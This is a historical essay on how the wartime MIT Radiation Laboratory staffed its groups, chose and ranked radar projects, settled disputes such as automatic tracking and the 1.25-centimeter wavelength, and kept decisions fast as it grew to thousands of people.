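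Promoting people quickly would have made this worse. A young group leader from a poor university could easily earn less than the people he led, especially if one of them came from a company. By 1942 the pay gaps were so large that the laboratory's administrators feared a collapse in morale, and new rules that year allowed merit raises for selected people. The selection must have given Wheeler Loomis more requests to refuse.

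### Moving between groups

Tape's career shows how often the laboratory could move one person. He held at least five jobs there in a little over three years:

- He started in the indicator group, as a generalist who was not an expert in electronics.
- He spent several months on a secret set of short guides to every American radar, written for generals and admirals. Each guide ran to no more than four pages, and he worked in a team with an artist and a photographer.
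- He led the small project already mentioned, on relay radar, which sent the picture from an airborne radar down to a ship.
- He joined the group making trainers, machines that fed false echoes into a radar set so that operators could practice.
- In October 1944 he went to England to take charge of work on airborne radar at the laboratory's British branch.

The third move followed a failure. Tape's team showed that relay radar worked, but the Navy turned it down because its ships had no room for the equipment, and the project ended after about a year. Tape was disappointed but told Nebeker that he couldn't complain. He had another job to go to, and it was not a lesser one. A laboratory that treats the leaders of canceled projects this way gives them less reason to keep a hopeless project alive.

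People were sometimes moved in order to spread knowledge. In late 1942 Bacher arranged for a Cornell physicist named McDaniel to join the laboratory and pass from group to group, collecting everything in radar electronics that might help the scientists working on the atomic bomb. Bacher said that those scientists had never heard of some of the vacuum tubes in everyday use at the laboratory. They could have obtained clearance to learn about the tubes, but they did not know to ask. McDaniel could collect this knowledge because the laboratory kept few secrets from its own staff.

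### The draft and Los Alamos

In the spring of 1944, the draft director demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Losing them all at once would have disrupted a substantial part of the program. Microwave work relied on young men trained in techniques that many older physicists had never learned, and these were also the men the Army wanted. The draft also took technicians, mechanics and draftsmen. The laboratory could replace some of them by recruiting and training women, but it had no quick way to train a microwave physicist.

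A year earlier the laboratory had voluntarily given up some of its best people. Robert Oppenheimer was setting up a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the atomic bomb, and he asked Rabi and Bacher for advice on organizing it. In April 1943 both attended its opening conference, the only outsiders there as far as Bacher could remember, and Oppenheimer asked them to join. They first went back to Cambridge to report on whether the bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, a speaker who is evidently Bacher says they privately told DuBridge the chances were about fifty-fifty.

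Given those odds, the laboratory let about twenty people leave for Los Alamos, including Bacher and Kenneth Bainbridge, one of DuBridge's first recruits. Rabi stayed as associate director but spent much of the rest of the war at Los Alamos. The twenty or so who left were perhaps 4 percent of the laboratory's scientists and engineers at the start of 1943, but several were very senior.

DuBridge let Bacher, a division head, go to Los Alamos in 1943, a year in which the radar laboratory grew by about 1,000 people. This was a much bigger sacrifice than releasing him at the end would have been. Greenstein writes that DuBridge released friends to Los Alamos as the laboratory's mission wound down. That may be true of some who left later, but it does not fit Bacher or the conference of April 1943.

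Bacher told Aaserud that many people at the laboratory never knew about the decision, and that some who did thought it utterly silly because they believed nobody could build such a weapon during the war. They had a reasonable argument, since radar was already helping to sink submarines and DuBridge was giving up people who were useful immediately for an even chance of a weapon later.

Ramsey's transfer took much longer. Oppenheimer recruited him in the spring of 1943, but he did not arrive until the fall. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted him, but this time Bowles, not the laboratory, refused to release him. Ramsey told Hoddeson that neither man had ever lost a request of this kind, and that each feared losing the next one if he gave way. Ramsey thought nobody much cared where he himself went. In the end he moved to Los Alamos but stayed on Bowles's payroll so that Bowles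 could save face.

### Favoring friends, and the gaps they left

A weakness of building an organization around people its leaders already know is that they know their friends best. DuBridge readily admitted that he had hired friends of his.

Bacher's case shows how recruiting through acquaintances worked. DuBridge had known him since 1929, and Rabi knew him well from a year Bacher spent teaching at Columbia. Bacher then brought in Tape and helped Higinbotham join. Each step was sensible because each man had worked with the next and could vouch for him, but a capable physicist outside this circle had nobody to do the same.

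In 1940 the circle included a large part of the country's nuclear physicists, so DuBridge's friends made up a fair share of the qualified candidates. The laboratory later recruited far more widely. By 1945 its staff came from 69 academic institutions and included people trained in physiology, music and anthropology. The leadership changed much less, and physicists continued to run the laboratory.

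DuBridge said that the difference between his laboratory of physicists and Terman's laboratory of engineers at Harvard was "really a personal thing," although the two did somewhat similar work. This counts against the method because, if he was right, neither director had worked out which profession the job needed. No one can say how many good leaders the Radiation Laboratory missed, because nobody kept a record of the people who were never considered.

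Hiring through friendship also hurt other institutions, because when a respected physicist left a university, his best students and colleagues tended to follow. Bacher said that R. Clifton Gibbs, who had hired him at Cornell, felt that the big laboratories were decimating the universities and that more of the war work could have been done where people already were. Bacher thought the work needed to be concentrated, but he did not dispute the damage. According to Tape, only one member of their Cornell research group ever went back.

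The other weakness is that a division designed around one person may not suit their successor. The laboratory had some protection against this because its divisions had associate heads, who would have known the work, and its rapid growth had given many younger people practice in leading. Tape thought that Lee Haworth was already running the indicator group by the time relay radar began, because Bacher had moved up. That part of Bacher's division therefore had an experienced leader when Bacher left for Los Alamos.

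Rabi was harder to replace. A successor could have taken over the Research Division, but Rabi also advised everyone informally. That role depended on his knowledge and reputation, and on his being at the laboratory, though from 1943 he was often two thousand miles away.

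## How projects were chosen and disagreements settled

Alfred Loomis's Microwave Committee chose the laboratory's first three projects on 18 October 1940, more than three weeks before the physicists held their opening meeting. German bombers were then attacking British cities at night, and according to Baxter, the British visitors urged the committee to put the night-fighter radar ahead of the gun-aiming radar and the navigation system.

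Later projects came from many more people. DuBridge told Aaserud that the early sets worked so well that people kept thinking of new ones. He named Rabi, Luis Alvarez and Ivan Getting as especially inventive. By 1942 the laboratory had too few people to work on all the good proposals. The Steering Committee had to rank them, but it is hard to establish how it ranked any particular radar, because the people who later described these decisions seldom mentioned the committee.

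### How the night fighter lost first place

Edward Bowen, a British radar physicist who stayed on at the laboratory as liaison officer, outlined what a night fighter's radar had to do. Edward Purcell, a physicist who came from Harvard in December 1940, recalled in an interview (*Edward M. Purcell*, Bryant, 1991) that Bowen taught the newcomers what they would need to fight a war with radar, though little about microwaves as such, and kept reminding them that the purpose was to shoot down bombers.

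The first set picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941, two days ahead of schedule, but it could not detect an aircraft. On 7 February the Microwave Committee was holding a gloomy meeting in Washington when it learned by telephone that the set had just followed a small plane out to two and a half miles. In March the laboratory flew a set that detected other planes up to five miles away.

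By then Britain had survived the German air offensive of 1940, and its most urgent problem was submarines. The laboratory flew its night-fighter radar over water on 27 March, with encouraging results. Soon afterwards it got strong echoes from a surfaced submarine three miles away, near New London, Connecticut. The physicists modified the set, added a map-like display and installed a version on the destroyer *Semmes* in May. By the end of the summer, the Navy had ordered a production model from Raytheon, and this model became one of the most widely used ship radars of the war.

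Within about six months, a change in the war and a good test result had moved the laboratory's effort to a new problem, without anyone having to cancel the night-fighter radar. In May 1941 the laboratory lent a radar set and two engineers to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was designing the first production model. A descendant of that model became the standard American night-fighter radar in 1943. Handing a project to a manufacturer was a painless way to lower its priority, because its supporters still got their radar.

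Work on LORAN, the navigation system, proceeded more quietly. Melville Eastham's group had nearly finished the research by September 1941, and the first stations began regular service on 1 October 1942.

### What started a later project

The laboratory had no standard route for proposing a radar. The examples below, from Baxter's history and Purcell's interview, began in quite different ways.

| Radar | What prompted it | What came of it |
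|---|---|---|
| Fifteen sets for the new P-61 night fighter | An Army request in February 1941 | The laboratory's first "crash program," a rush to build a small batch itself |
| Search radar for airships | Interest among officers at the Lakehurst naval air station in October 1941 | A design agreed in February 1942, which airships and patrol planes used all over the world |
| Microwave Early Warning (MEW) | Fear of Japanese attacks on the West Coast in early 1942 | Service in Europe in 1944 |
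| SM, for directing fighters from an aircraft carrier | Night fighters at sea needed guidance from their ship | A prototype on the carrier *Lexington* in March 1943 |
| H2X bombing radar | The coarse picture from the British bombing radar, H2S | The main radar for bombing through cloud |
| Mortar-locating radar | A visit from a Signal Corps captain | Successful detection of shells, but probably no use in battle |

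The airship radar shows how consultation could work when officers already wanted something. Representatives of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics visited the laboratory on 17 February 1942, about four months after the first interest at Lakehurst. They decided that the set should use a new lightweight pulser (the unit that powers the transmitter) that a manufacturer was already producing. The finished radar weighed 300 pounds and could detect a convoy at 85 sea miles.

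The mortar radar began much less formally. Purcell's group was working at 1.25 centimeters, far from any practical use, and had little contact with the services. A young captain named Vollum came to see them because he thought such a short wavelength might give a sharp enough beam to follow a mortar shell in flight. A computer could then extend the shell's path back to the mortar's position, and guns could fire there. The group easily detected shells at 2,000 yards but never built the computer. Purcell thought Vollum was the smartest Signal Corps officer they dealt with.

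### Selling radar to officers who had not asked for it

Many of the laboratory's ideas had neither a backer like Vollum nor a written military requirement. To argue for a requirement, as Rabi did, the physicists had to know what the services needed, sometimes better than the officers did.

They learned some of this on visits. In the summer of 1942, Rabi took Purcell to Britain for about a month. They visited the headquarters of Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines. A huge map of the Atlantic there had a pin for every ship sunk, and Purcell remembered that there was hardly room for another between Maine and Florida. He had not understood until then how serious the war at sea was. Purcell was a junior scientist who mostly worked on components, and the trip shows that the laboratory didn't limit this kind of knowledge to the people who dealt with the military.

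A working radar was the most persuasive thing the physicists could offer. In March 1942 they sent a specially equipped Liberator bomber, *Dumbo I*, to Northern Ireland for tests against submarines. In April they demonstrated a second one to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and senior Army officers. The laboratory's model shop hurriedly built seventeen of these radar sets, and fourteen reached the British between August and December.

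The laboratory also equipped a squadron of B-18 bombers under Colonel William Dolan with ten similar sets. At the beginning of April 1942 one of Dolan's planes found a submarine eleven miles away and bombed it. The next day another, with two laboratory men operating the radar, found a Navy plane that had come down fifty miles out at sea and guided a destroyer to it.

The laboratory and its model shop directly supplied about $25 million worth of this hand-built equipment, less than one percent of the $3 billion in radar that the services had received by July 1945. It was valuable because officers could try a new kind of radar in action a year or more before a factory could deliver one, and could then base their requests for it on experience.

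The Army and Navy also kept officers at the laboratory, some of them full-time. DuBridge told Aaserud that the physicists and officers had been rather suspicious of each other at first. The physicists disliked the military's emphasis on secrecy, and the officers worried that the physicists were careless about spies. But the resident officers soon shared the laboratory's enthusiasm, which must have helped when they wrote to their headquarters. Senior commanders visited too, and DuBridge's circle was in constant touch with a General McClellan of the Air Force about development, manufacture and training.

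Norman Ramsey and a major wrote the Air Force's three-year radar plan over a weekend in 1942. Ramsey told Hoddeson he learned from this that whoever writes the first draft determines most of what follows, because everyone above him makes only small changes. Ramsey had come to Washington on the laboratory's behalf, so the laboratory was helping to write the requirements it had earlier complained it could not find.

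That was an obvious conflict of interest, because people who had designed a radar were telling the customer how many to buy. The main protection was that the services paid for production and could say no, as the Navy did with Gerald Tape's relay radar. Asking at the start whether the ships had space for it might have saved most of the year his team spent on it.

### How many Germans will it kill?

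According to an often-told story, Rabi responded to new ideas by asking how many Germans they would kill. The wording has no firm source and is safest treated as an anecdote. The nearest first-hand evidence is Purcell's interview with Bryant, in which Purcell said that Rabi helped people keep their minds on what they ought to be doing at each stage, because they had a war to win.

Rabi did not apply such a test literally. Purcell's group, which worked under him in the Research Division, was free to follow a good idea without fitting it into any program or knowing what it was good for. Purcell described Rabi as protecting that freedom. Robert Dicke, a member of the group, used it to invent a radiometer, which measures the faint microwaves given off by anything warm. It was sensitive enough to detect a lighted cigar held at the end of the pipe leading to its receiver.

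Dicke's radiometer killed no Germans, and LORAN killed none directly. If Rabi did ask how many Germans a project would kill, the question probably served to make a physicist explain how an idea would get from the laboratory to the people fighting. It would have been reasonable to ask an engineer who wanted fifty people for a new radar, but Rabi evidently knew that it would have been a mistake to ask Dicke.

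### Automatic tracking

The laboratory's best-documented technical dispute was over how to aim anti-aircraft guns. The main account is Wheeler Loomis's *Louis Nicot Ridenour, Jr* (1959), an obituary of the physicist who started the dispute. Ridenour joined the laboratory from the University of Pennsylvania in January 1941, aged 29, and soon led a group of young men who called themselves Ridenour's Rangers. He was charming, optimistic and openly impatient with people he thought foolish, and Loomis says he made many enemies.

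At least five programs in Britain, Canada and the United States were trying to build a radar that would continuously report an aircraft's direction, angle of elevation and distance. They all wanted to use the new magnetron, but Ridenour's group disagreed with all the others on two points.

The first was the antenna. The others planned to transmit from one antenna and receive with another, because a transmitter's pulse could destroy a sensitive receiver connected to the same antenna. Ridenour wanted a single antenna for both, which required a fast switch, known as a T-R box, to protect the receiver during each pulse and reconnect it in time for the echo. The switch was usually a small gas-filled gap in the line to the receiver. The powerful outgoing pulse made the gas conduct, which blocked the path, and the gas then recovered in time to let the weak echo through.

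The Naval Research Laboratory had already made a single antenna work at longer wavelengths, but nobody had a good switch for microwaves. Purcell told Bryant that when the physicists first drew their radar as a diagram of boxes, they included one for this switch without any idea what would go in it. One early version for three-centimeter waves was three machine screws in a metal pipe, with the pulse sparking across the air between them. Purcell thought the laboratory did not properly understand these switches until around the end of 1942.

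The second disagreement was about who or what would turn the antenna. In the rival designs, the radar would show its operators how far the antenna was pointing off the target, and they would correct it with handwheels. Ridenour wanted electric motors to do it. His group used Alfred Loomis's conical scanning, with the beam tilted slightly and spinning around the antenna's axis:

1. If the aircraft is exactly on the axis, the echo stays equally strong all the way around.
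2. If the aircraft moves to the right, the echo becomes stronger whenever the beam swings right and weaker when it swings left.
3. The size of this variation shows how far off the antenna is, and its timing shows in which direction.
4. The radar turns the variation into a current for the motors, which move the antenna until the variation disappears.

Motors would be more precise than people, and Ridenour added that they had the advantage of "freedom from hangover."

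Ridenour's opponents had sensible reasons for caution. He was relying on a switch that did not yet exist, and if it had failed, his radar would have failed too. A trained operator could also keep turning a wheel smoothly when an echo faded for a moment, but somebody had to design an automatic system to cope with that. Loomis's obituary does not give the opponents' case at any length, and DuBridge and Getting were among his sources.

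The strongest evidence for Ridenour came in February 1942, when the Army's Coast Artillery Board tested the group's complete radar, which was mounted in a truck. Baxter reports that it measured direction to within six hundredths of a degree and distance to within twenty yards. At 10,000 yards, that angle amounts to an error of about ten yards sideways. The Canadian radar for the same purpose had followed British practice, but the test showed that the group's bolder design could work.

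The argument continued anyway. Ridenour left to become a consultant to the Secretary of War, and Getting took over the detailed development. The National Academies' *Ivan A. Getting* lists him as head of the division responsible for fire control and Army radar. According to Wheeler Loomis, Getting showed that the set consistently outperformed its competitors, but he still had to fight to stop people from putting the handwheels back.

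Ridenour, meanwhile, was touring North Africa in a jeep. Military police arrested him at the front as a suspicious character because he was wearing a slouch hat, a tweed jacket, Army trousers and tennis shoes. He explained that the Army had designated no battle dress for expert consultants, so he had designed his own. He wore the same clothes to visit the commanding general and explain why the general needed the new radar. The general's request to Washington was the last step before production.

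A Signal Corps record, InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), shows that a committee recommended revising the military characteristics, the official statement of what the set should do, only on 28 December 1942, ten months after the Coast Artillery test. Allied troops had first landed in North Africa that November, so Ridenour's visit cannot have been much earlier than the recommendation. Counting from his arrival at the laboratory, the dispute therefore lasted nearly two years.

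The Coast Artillery's measurements settled whether automatic tracking worked, but the Army bought it because a general asked for it. Wheeler Loomis, who sat on the Steering Committee, calls the controversy "bitter and expensive" and never mentions the committee. It had no power over the rival programs or the Army. But the laboratory's leaders could keep giving Ridenour's group people and money, and they evidently did so for more than a year while almost everyone else in the field thought the group was wrong.

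Bush and Alfred Loomis also arranged an unusual check on the design. While the experimental radar was on trial at Deer Island in Boston Harbor, they asked the physicist Winfield Salisbury to find out how easily an enemy could jam it. Salisbury recalls in *SCR-584 Jamming* that they told him to report directly to Bush. DuBridge and Getting therefore could not soften his findings before Bush saw them. It was a modest precaution for a radar the Army would rely on heavily, and it gave the designers time to make changes before the Germans found a weakness.

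Ridenour got into another argument in 1944, when German flying bombs began to cross the Channel. He thought the British had placed their defenses badly. Guns ringed London, where shooting down a bomb only changed which part of the city it hit, and fighters patrolled the sea. He campaigned to move the radar-controlled guns to the south coast. Wheeler Loomis says the share of bombs intercepted then rose from a few percent to over 90 percent. Loomis gives Ridenour nearly all the credit for the move, which is too generous, since British commanders made the decision. New shells with proximity fuses, which set them off near their target, also contributed much to the improvement.

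### Running projects side by side

The laboratory could settle some disagreements by pursuing both options. During 1942, when ten-centimeter radars were only just reaching the production lines, it spent heavily on developing three-centimeter sets. The shorter wavelength promised a much clearer picture, but it needed new versions of nearly every component. DuBridge's laboratory did both jobs at once, where a cautious director would have finished the first before starting the second. Baxter considers the three-centimeter work the laboratory's greatest triumph of that year.

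Alvarez's projects also ran alongside simpler alternatives. He had come to MIT from Berkeley in 1940, and one of his main ideas was a new kind of antenna, the linear array. This is a long row of small radiators whose waves reinforce one another in one direction and largely cancel in others, forming a beam that narrows as the row gets longer.

The laboratory used a linear array in the MEW, which needed a million watts of power, a convoy of five trucks and a company of soldiers. It covered such a large area that it had four screens, so that several people could direct aircraft at once. The MEW took about two years to go from idea to regular use. It was meant to detect a Japanese attack on the West Coast, but by then such an attack was no longer likely. One set went to Start Point in Devon instead, and on D-Day its operators directed American fighters off Brittany, sent fighter-bombers to their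 targets and helped to rescue airmen from the Channel.

A strict review in 1943 might well have stopped the MEW, since it was expensive, late and designed for a danger that had passed. It is unclear whether the Steering Committee ever held one. Alvarez, who originated the project, left MIT in 1943, according to the National Academies, so the work also had to continue without him. The MEW's success is a fair argument against canceling a radar as soon as its original purpose disappears. But it could be put to a new use because long range and a clear view of many aircraft are useful almost anywhere, while a more specialized set would have had no other use.

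Eagle, Alvarez's bombing radar, put a linear array about 16 feet long into a small extra wing beneath the aircraft. At a wavelength of three centimeters, an antenna of that length gives a beam roughly 100 yards wide at ten miles, while a dish two and a half feet across, about the size that fitted under a heavy bomber, gives one about 700 yards wide. The narrower beam meant Eagle could show a bombardier groups of buildings where a dish would show only the town.

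But bomber crews over Germany needed something quickly. Ridenour, who had returned from North Africa to lead the airborne radar division, insisted that its bombing radar be simple, rugged and fast to manufacture. George Valley developed H2X to meet those requirements, using an ordinary dish, and American bombers were using it over Germany by the end of 1943. Wheeler Loomis says it became the mainstay of the Air Force. Eagle did not reach combat until the last summer of the war, when B-29s used it against Japanese oil refineries.

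If the laboratory had been able to pursue only one of the two, Ridenour's would clearly have been the better choice. Eagle was the better radar, but it arrived too late to affect the war in Europe. Continuing with both gave the Air Force a usable set in time and a more accurate one for later, but it took up skilled people who could have worked on something else. Nobody seems to have recorded how the Steering Committee weighed that drawback. The discussion may have been uncomfortable, since Baxter's list of the committee's members includes both Ridenour and Alvarez. Their thorough understanding of the projects helped the committee, but each had his own project to defend.

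### Rulings

Some questions did end with a decision from above, such as DuBridge's 1942 compromise over the laboratory's structure. Purcell told Bryant that technical matters came under DuBridge, and that Wheeler Loomis stayed out of them although he was a perfectly good physicist. Purcell added that the laboratory was full of bright people who believed strongly in their own opinions, so DuBridge must have had plenty to settle. When Bryant asked Purcell whether he had had enough influence on decisions, Purcell thought the question almost meaningless, because a "no" would only mean that the laboratory had sometimes decided against him.

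Bush intervened in the work on landing aircraft in fog. The laboratory set up a group under Alvarez in late 1941 to study this and related problems. The first system sent out a radio path for the pilot to follow down to the runway, so every aircraft would need a special receiver. During that work, Bush appointed a committee under Alfred Loomis to recommend which landing systems to develop. The final system combined the MEW's antenna with a new radar bombsight. Radar on the ground followed the aircraft, and a controller told the pilot by radio how to correct his course.

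The new method worked well in its first test, at Quonset Point in Rhode Island on 26 December 1942, about a year after the group started. Its great practical advantage was that the aircraft needed only its ordinary radio. Baxter does not say whether Loomis's committee chose this method or merely approved it. Either way, the laboratory's managers did not make the final decision on a project that several agencies cared about.

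OSRD and the laboratory moved the work on jamming enemy radar to Harvard. The Navy had asked for this work in December 1941, and NDRC gave it to the Radiation Laboratory, where Frederick Terman led it. Secrecy made this awkward from the start, because Terman's group could learn anything it liked from the radar designers but could tell them nothing in return. Baxter says there was also a feeling that people with a different objective needed their own place and team spirit. OSRD signed a contract with Harvard in March 1942, and about 110 people moved there in July.

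That decision took only about three months, much less time than the argument over automatic tracking. It was easier because Terman's group kept its work and its leader. But the move cut most of the radar designers off from the people who knew the most about defeating radar, and Purcell recalled that the Harvard laboratory was closed to them.

### The wavelength that water vapor absorbed

The laboratory made one of its most damaging technical mistakes with little argument. After three centimeters, the natural next step was a wavelength about two and a half times shorter. A laboratory at Columbia University was making experimental magnetrons for this range, but each operated at a slightly different wavelength. A magnetron, a receiver and the metal pipes between them must all be designed for the same wavelength, so the groups designing them needed to agree on one.

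They settled the wavelength at a meeting at Columbia, which Purcell attended as head of the laboratory's group. He remembered Dorothy and Carol Montgomery from his own group, Polykarp Kusch and Jerry Kellogg from Columbia, and two or three others being there. They chose 1.25 centimeters, mainly because it was close to what the tubes were already producing and easy to remember.

Purcell's group had an experimental radar on the roof at MIT and measured its progress by the echo from a water tower six miles away. Probably in the spring of 1943, the radar's range gradually began to get worse, even though each new component was better than the last. The spring air was becoming more humid, and the physicists had chosen almost the worst wavelength available, since water vapor absorbs microwaves strongly at wavelengths close to 1.25 centimeters.

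Absorption does much more harm at long range than at short range, because the pulse has to cross the damp air twice. Suppose that the air removes one decibel, about a fifth of the power, for every kilometer traveled. Even in dry air the echo weakens as the fourth power of the distance. The maximum range R in damp air then follows from the range R₀ in dry air:

40 log₁₀(R₀/R) = 2R, with both distances in kilometers.

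With an illustrative loss of one decibel per kilometer, a radar with a range of 20 kilometers in dry air would reach only about 8, while one with a range of 2 kilometers would still reach about 1.65. The same wavelength could therefore be useless for finding ships and quite acceptable for finding mortar shells.

Purcell used much the same reasoning to defend the work. The available tubes were too weak for long-range radar at 1.25 centimeters anyway, so he thought the absorption ruled out little that would otherwise have been practical. The services took the absorption far more seriously because they were used to radars that worked in any weather, and he found their reaction understandable. In hindsight he would have chosen 1.8 centimeters, giving up a little sharpness to avoid most of the absorption.

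John Van Vleck, a Harvard physicist who worked for both the Radiation Laboratory and Terman's laboratory, identified the cause from the energy levels of the water molecule. A group at Michigan had measured the relevant spectrum just before the war. Purcell thought that someone who studied those measurements could have warned of an absorption line nearby, though not exactly where it was. This would have taken one well-informed person some time in a library, whereas changing the wavelength later meant redesigning nearly every component.

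Charles Townes, who was developing a radar at about this wavelength at Bell Telephone Laboratories, may have warned Washington that it would not work. An unsigned web page, *Charles Townes*, says he did, and that the military replied that it had already made the decision. The page gives no evidence, and it describes the wavelength as the military's idea, which does not fit Purcell's memory of the meeting at Columbia. Both accounts could be partly right if the physicists chose the wavelength and the services then refused to reconsider it.

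Purcell insisted that he was to blame for the choice of wavelength, not Rabi, whom others had accused. A handful of people had made the choice, partly because the number was easy to remember. Purcell did not mention the Steering Committee in connection with it, and there is no sign that the committee reviewed it. The committee normally left technical matters to the groups, which was sensible when a group could correct its own mistakes. The designers of a poor receiver could replace that one component in a few months, but the choice of wavelength committed several laboratories and their manufacturers for years.

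## How decisions stayed fast as the staff reached thousands

Decision speed means the time between somebody raising a question and somebody acting on the answer. A laboratory can decide quickly and do the technical work slowly, or the reverse. The physicists who met at Columbia settled on a wavelength of 1.25 centimeters in one meeting, and several laboratories then spent years building equipment for it. The Radiation Laboratory's gun-aiming radar did very well in Army tests in February 1942, but the argument over its automatic tracking continued after that.

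The decision to send Stever to London was quick, but his preparation and journey took longer. According to the memoir published by the National Academies, DuBridge telephoned on a Saturday in early fall 1942 to ask whether he would go there as OSRD's radar liaison officer, and Stever accepted during the call. In the account Bryant (1993) recorded in *Oral-History*, Stever first toured the radar laboratories of the armed services and the big companies. He left New York on 1 January 1943 and took nineteen days to arrive, thirteen of them stuck in Bermuda.

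### Doubling times and pairs of people

DuBridge told Aaserud that he had at first expected to need 30 or 40 people. When Aaserud asked how the growth to 4,000 had affected his own work, DuBridge replied that it had simply given him more to keep track of.

If a staff grows at a steady percentage rate from N₁ to N₂ people in t months, it doubles every t × log 2 / log(N₂/N₁) months. The laboratory went from about 30 people to 500 in roughly 14 months, which means that it doubled every three and a half months. It took another 42 months to reach 3,897, doubling on average every 14 months. Most of that later growth came early:

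| Period | Employees | Doubling time | People added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 1940 to early 1942 | about 30 to 500 | 3.5 months | about 34 |
| Early 1942 to the start of 1943 | 500 to 1,700 | 6 months | about 110 |
| 1943 | 1,700 to 2,700 | 18 months | about 83 |
| Start of 1944 to August 1945 | 2,700 to 3,897 | 37 months | about 61 |

When a staff doubles every three and a half months, half of the people have been there for less than three and a half months and don't yet know whom to ask. By 1945 a typical employee had been at the laboratory much longer, although departures kept the share of newcomers higher than the table suggests. About 2,300 people had already left by the time the staff peaked.

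The number of possible pairs of people grows faster than the staff. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 people make 435 pairs, 500 make 124,750, and 3,897 make about 7.6 million. The 1,189 scientists and engineers alone made about 706,000 pairs, while a committee of twenty has 190.

Nobody at the laboratory needed to talk to everyone else, so 7.6 million is a generous upper limit. A simpler calculation gives a better idea of the load on the leaders. If every hundred employees had produced one question a week for the Steering Committee, it would have received five a week in early 1942 and 39 a week in August 1945. If it could deal with ten a week, the 1945 backlog would have grown by 29 a week and exceeded 200 after two months. To keep its work at the 1942 level, the committee would have needed other people to settle about seven of every eight questions.

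### A fixed meeting with little on the agenda

With a weekly meeting, no question has to wait more than seven days to be heard. If questions come up at random times, the average wait is three and a half days, compared with about two weeks for a monthly meeting. A fixed day also avoids having to find a time when twenty people are free, and it must have helped a director who went to Washington nearly every week.

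The committee could get through its business in a weekly meeting because it set priorities and left methods to the groups. With nearly fifty radars under way, a three-hour meeting would have had less than four minutes for each, even with no time spent on buildings, pay or the draft. Delegation probably sped up decisions more than the weekly schedule did.

The LORAN group, which employed only 73 people, shows the kind of decision a group could make for itself. It had planned to use radio waves at 30 megahertz, but in the summer of 1941 it found that lower-frequency waves reflected from the upper atmosphere were steady enough to give a ship's position from more than a thousand miles away. By September it had switched to 2 megahertz. This changed the basis of the whole system, but the group had made the measurements and would do the redesign, so a committee of radar specialists would have had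 little to add.

In Henney's volume, Compton credited much of the laboratory's success to the staff's opportunity to take responsibility and initiative. The contract at first put the laboratory under the general supervision of MIT's electrical engineering department, but MIT and NDRC agreed from the beginning that the laboratory should run itself as soon as possible.

Delegating is easier when you know the judgment of the people you delegate to. DuBridge wrote in the same volume that most of the laboratory's key leaders had arrived by 1 January 1941. So while the staff grew more than a hundredfold, the people at the top mostly dealt with colleagues they had worked with since the first winter. Some important leaders, including Bacher and Alvarez, left in 1943, but the laboratory never had to assemble a new set of leaders while it was growing.

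The British branch needed even more freedom, because its staff could not easily consult the main laboratory. It eventually had about 100 people, most of them at air bases. Scientists arriving from America at first worked through OSRD's mission in London. Stever told Bryant that the head of the mission and the first director of the branch fought small battles over control. The branch soon made its own contacts. By early 1944 new arrivals were going to the branch as soon as the embassy had processed them, and Stever remembered the system as very fast.

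Compton described another way of saving time. He, DuBridge and Alfred Loomis sat on a radar committee under the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, with Rabi as its chief analyst. To make its discussions practical, the committee imagined an army crossing the Atlantic, landing in North Africa and fighting up through Italy. At each stage the members asked whether radar would help and whether a suitable set existed. If none did, they worked out what a new one should do and how urgently it was needed.

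According to Compton, the military and civilian laboratories started on the resulting program while the committee was still talking, because their representatives were present. Nobody had to write up a decision and send it to them. Compton dated the exercise to early 1943 and said the committee knew nothing of any real plan. One of those statements must be wrong, since the Allies had landed in North Africa in November 1942.

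### Going straight to the person who knows

At the Radiation Laboratory, an engineer who wanted a better receiver went to the receiver group and asked. In a strict hierarchy, he would have asked his group leader, who would have asked his division head. The request would then have gone to the division in charge of receivers and down through two more people. That would have taken five conversations, and anyone in between could have been away or misunderstood the problem.

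Jerrold Zacharias did this across an ocean. The laboratory made small silicon crystals for radar receivers by what it thought was the British method, but fewer of its crystals were reliable. He cabled Stever in London and asked him to find out why. Stever spent a day at the British General Electric works comparing the two processes step by step with the chief engineer, and they found no difference. Stever then noticed that the woman packing the finished crystals tapped each one lightly on the table. When he asked why, she said they got better returns that way. Stever, who told the story with some amusement, said that reporting this solved the problem. A formal request between the two governments would probably have produced a copy of the written procedure that left out the tapping.

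Direct requests work less well when too many people want the same thing. A receiver group with dozens of customers could not help them all at once, and the customers could not settle among themselves whose radar mattered more. The Steering Committee's ranking of projects helped settle this between meetings. If a group leader knew that a submarine-hunting radar came ahead of a harbor radar, he could decide whom to help first without asking anyone.

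The arrangement also caused some irritation. Guerlac wrote that there was friction between the groups building components and those building complete radars, which had different temperaments and priorities. He still thought their dependence on each other was one of the best things about the laboratory, because they learned so much from it.

### The group leaders' meeting

DuBridge also met with all the group leaders every week or two, "just to exchange information." There were thirty or more of them, so the meeting brought the number of people who had to keep up with one another back to about what it had been in December 1940, when the laboratory had thirty physicists.

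People were probably more honest at the meeting because it didn't set priorities. A division head who told the Steering Committee that his receiver was behind schedule might have lost people to another project that afternoon, while a group leader who described the same trouble to thirty colleagues was more likely to get suggestions. DuBridge told Aaserud that ideas from one part of the laboratory spread to others and prompted new ones there, which he considered part of the reason for the laboratory's success.

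It also made the direct requests possible, since an engineer can only go to the right person if somebody in his group knows who that is. But a two-hour meeting of thirty group leaders took up sixty working hours of some of the busiest people in the building. That would be hard to justify for a meeting that decided nothing, unless it saved them from duplicating work or waiting for answers a colleague already had.

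### No secrets inside, with one exception

According to DuBridge, the laboratory kept no secrets from its own staff and made every effort to spread information. Secrecy slows decisions because somebody must first decide who may know about the problem. It also keeps people from learning who could help them, which is why the bomb scientists had not known to ask about the laboratory's vacuum tubes.

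The exception was the work on jamming enemy radar, which Terman's group did at MIT until the group moved to Harvard in 1942. The authorities considered this work especially secret, presumably because anyone who knows how to jam a German radar knows a good deal about jamming an American one. DuBridge said the two laboratories stayed in fairly active contact after the move, but "we were told that we shouldn't be too interactive." A designer therefore couldn't just walk over and ask how easily an enemy could jam his radar. For the SCR-584, Bush and Alfred Loomis had to send somebody specially to find out.

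Telling thousands of people about secret weapons was a risk, but DuBridge said that as far as anyone knew, nothing had leaked to Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union.

Openness did not ensure that people were well informed. In September 1943 Stever came back from London for two months and gave a talk at the laboratory summarizing everything he knew about British radar operations. Staff who heard it immediately complained to DuBridge that they had never had such a complete account of American radar. Ridenour gave them one the following week.

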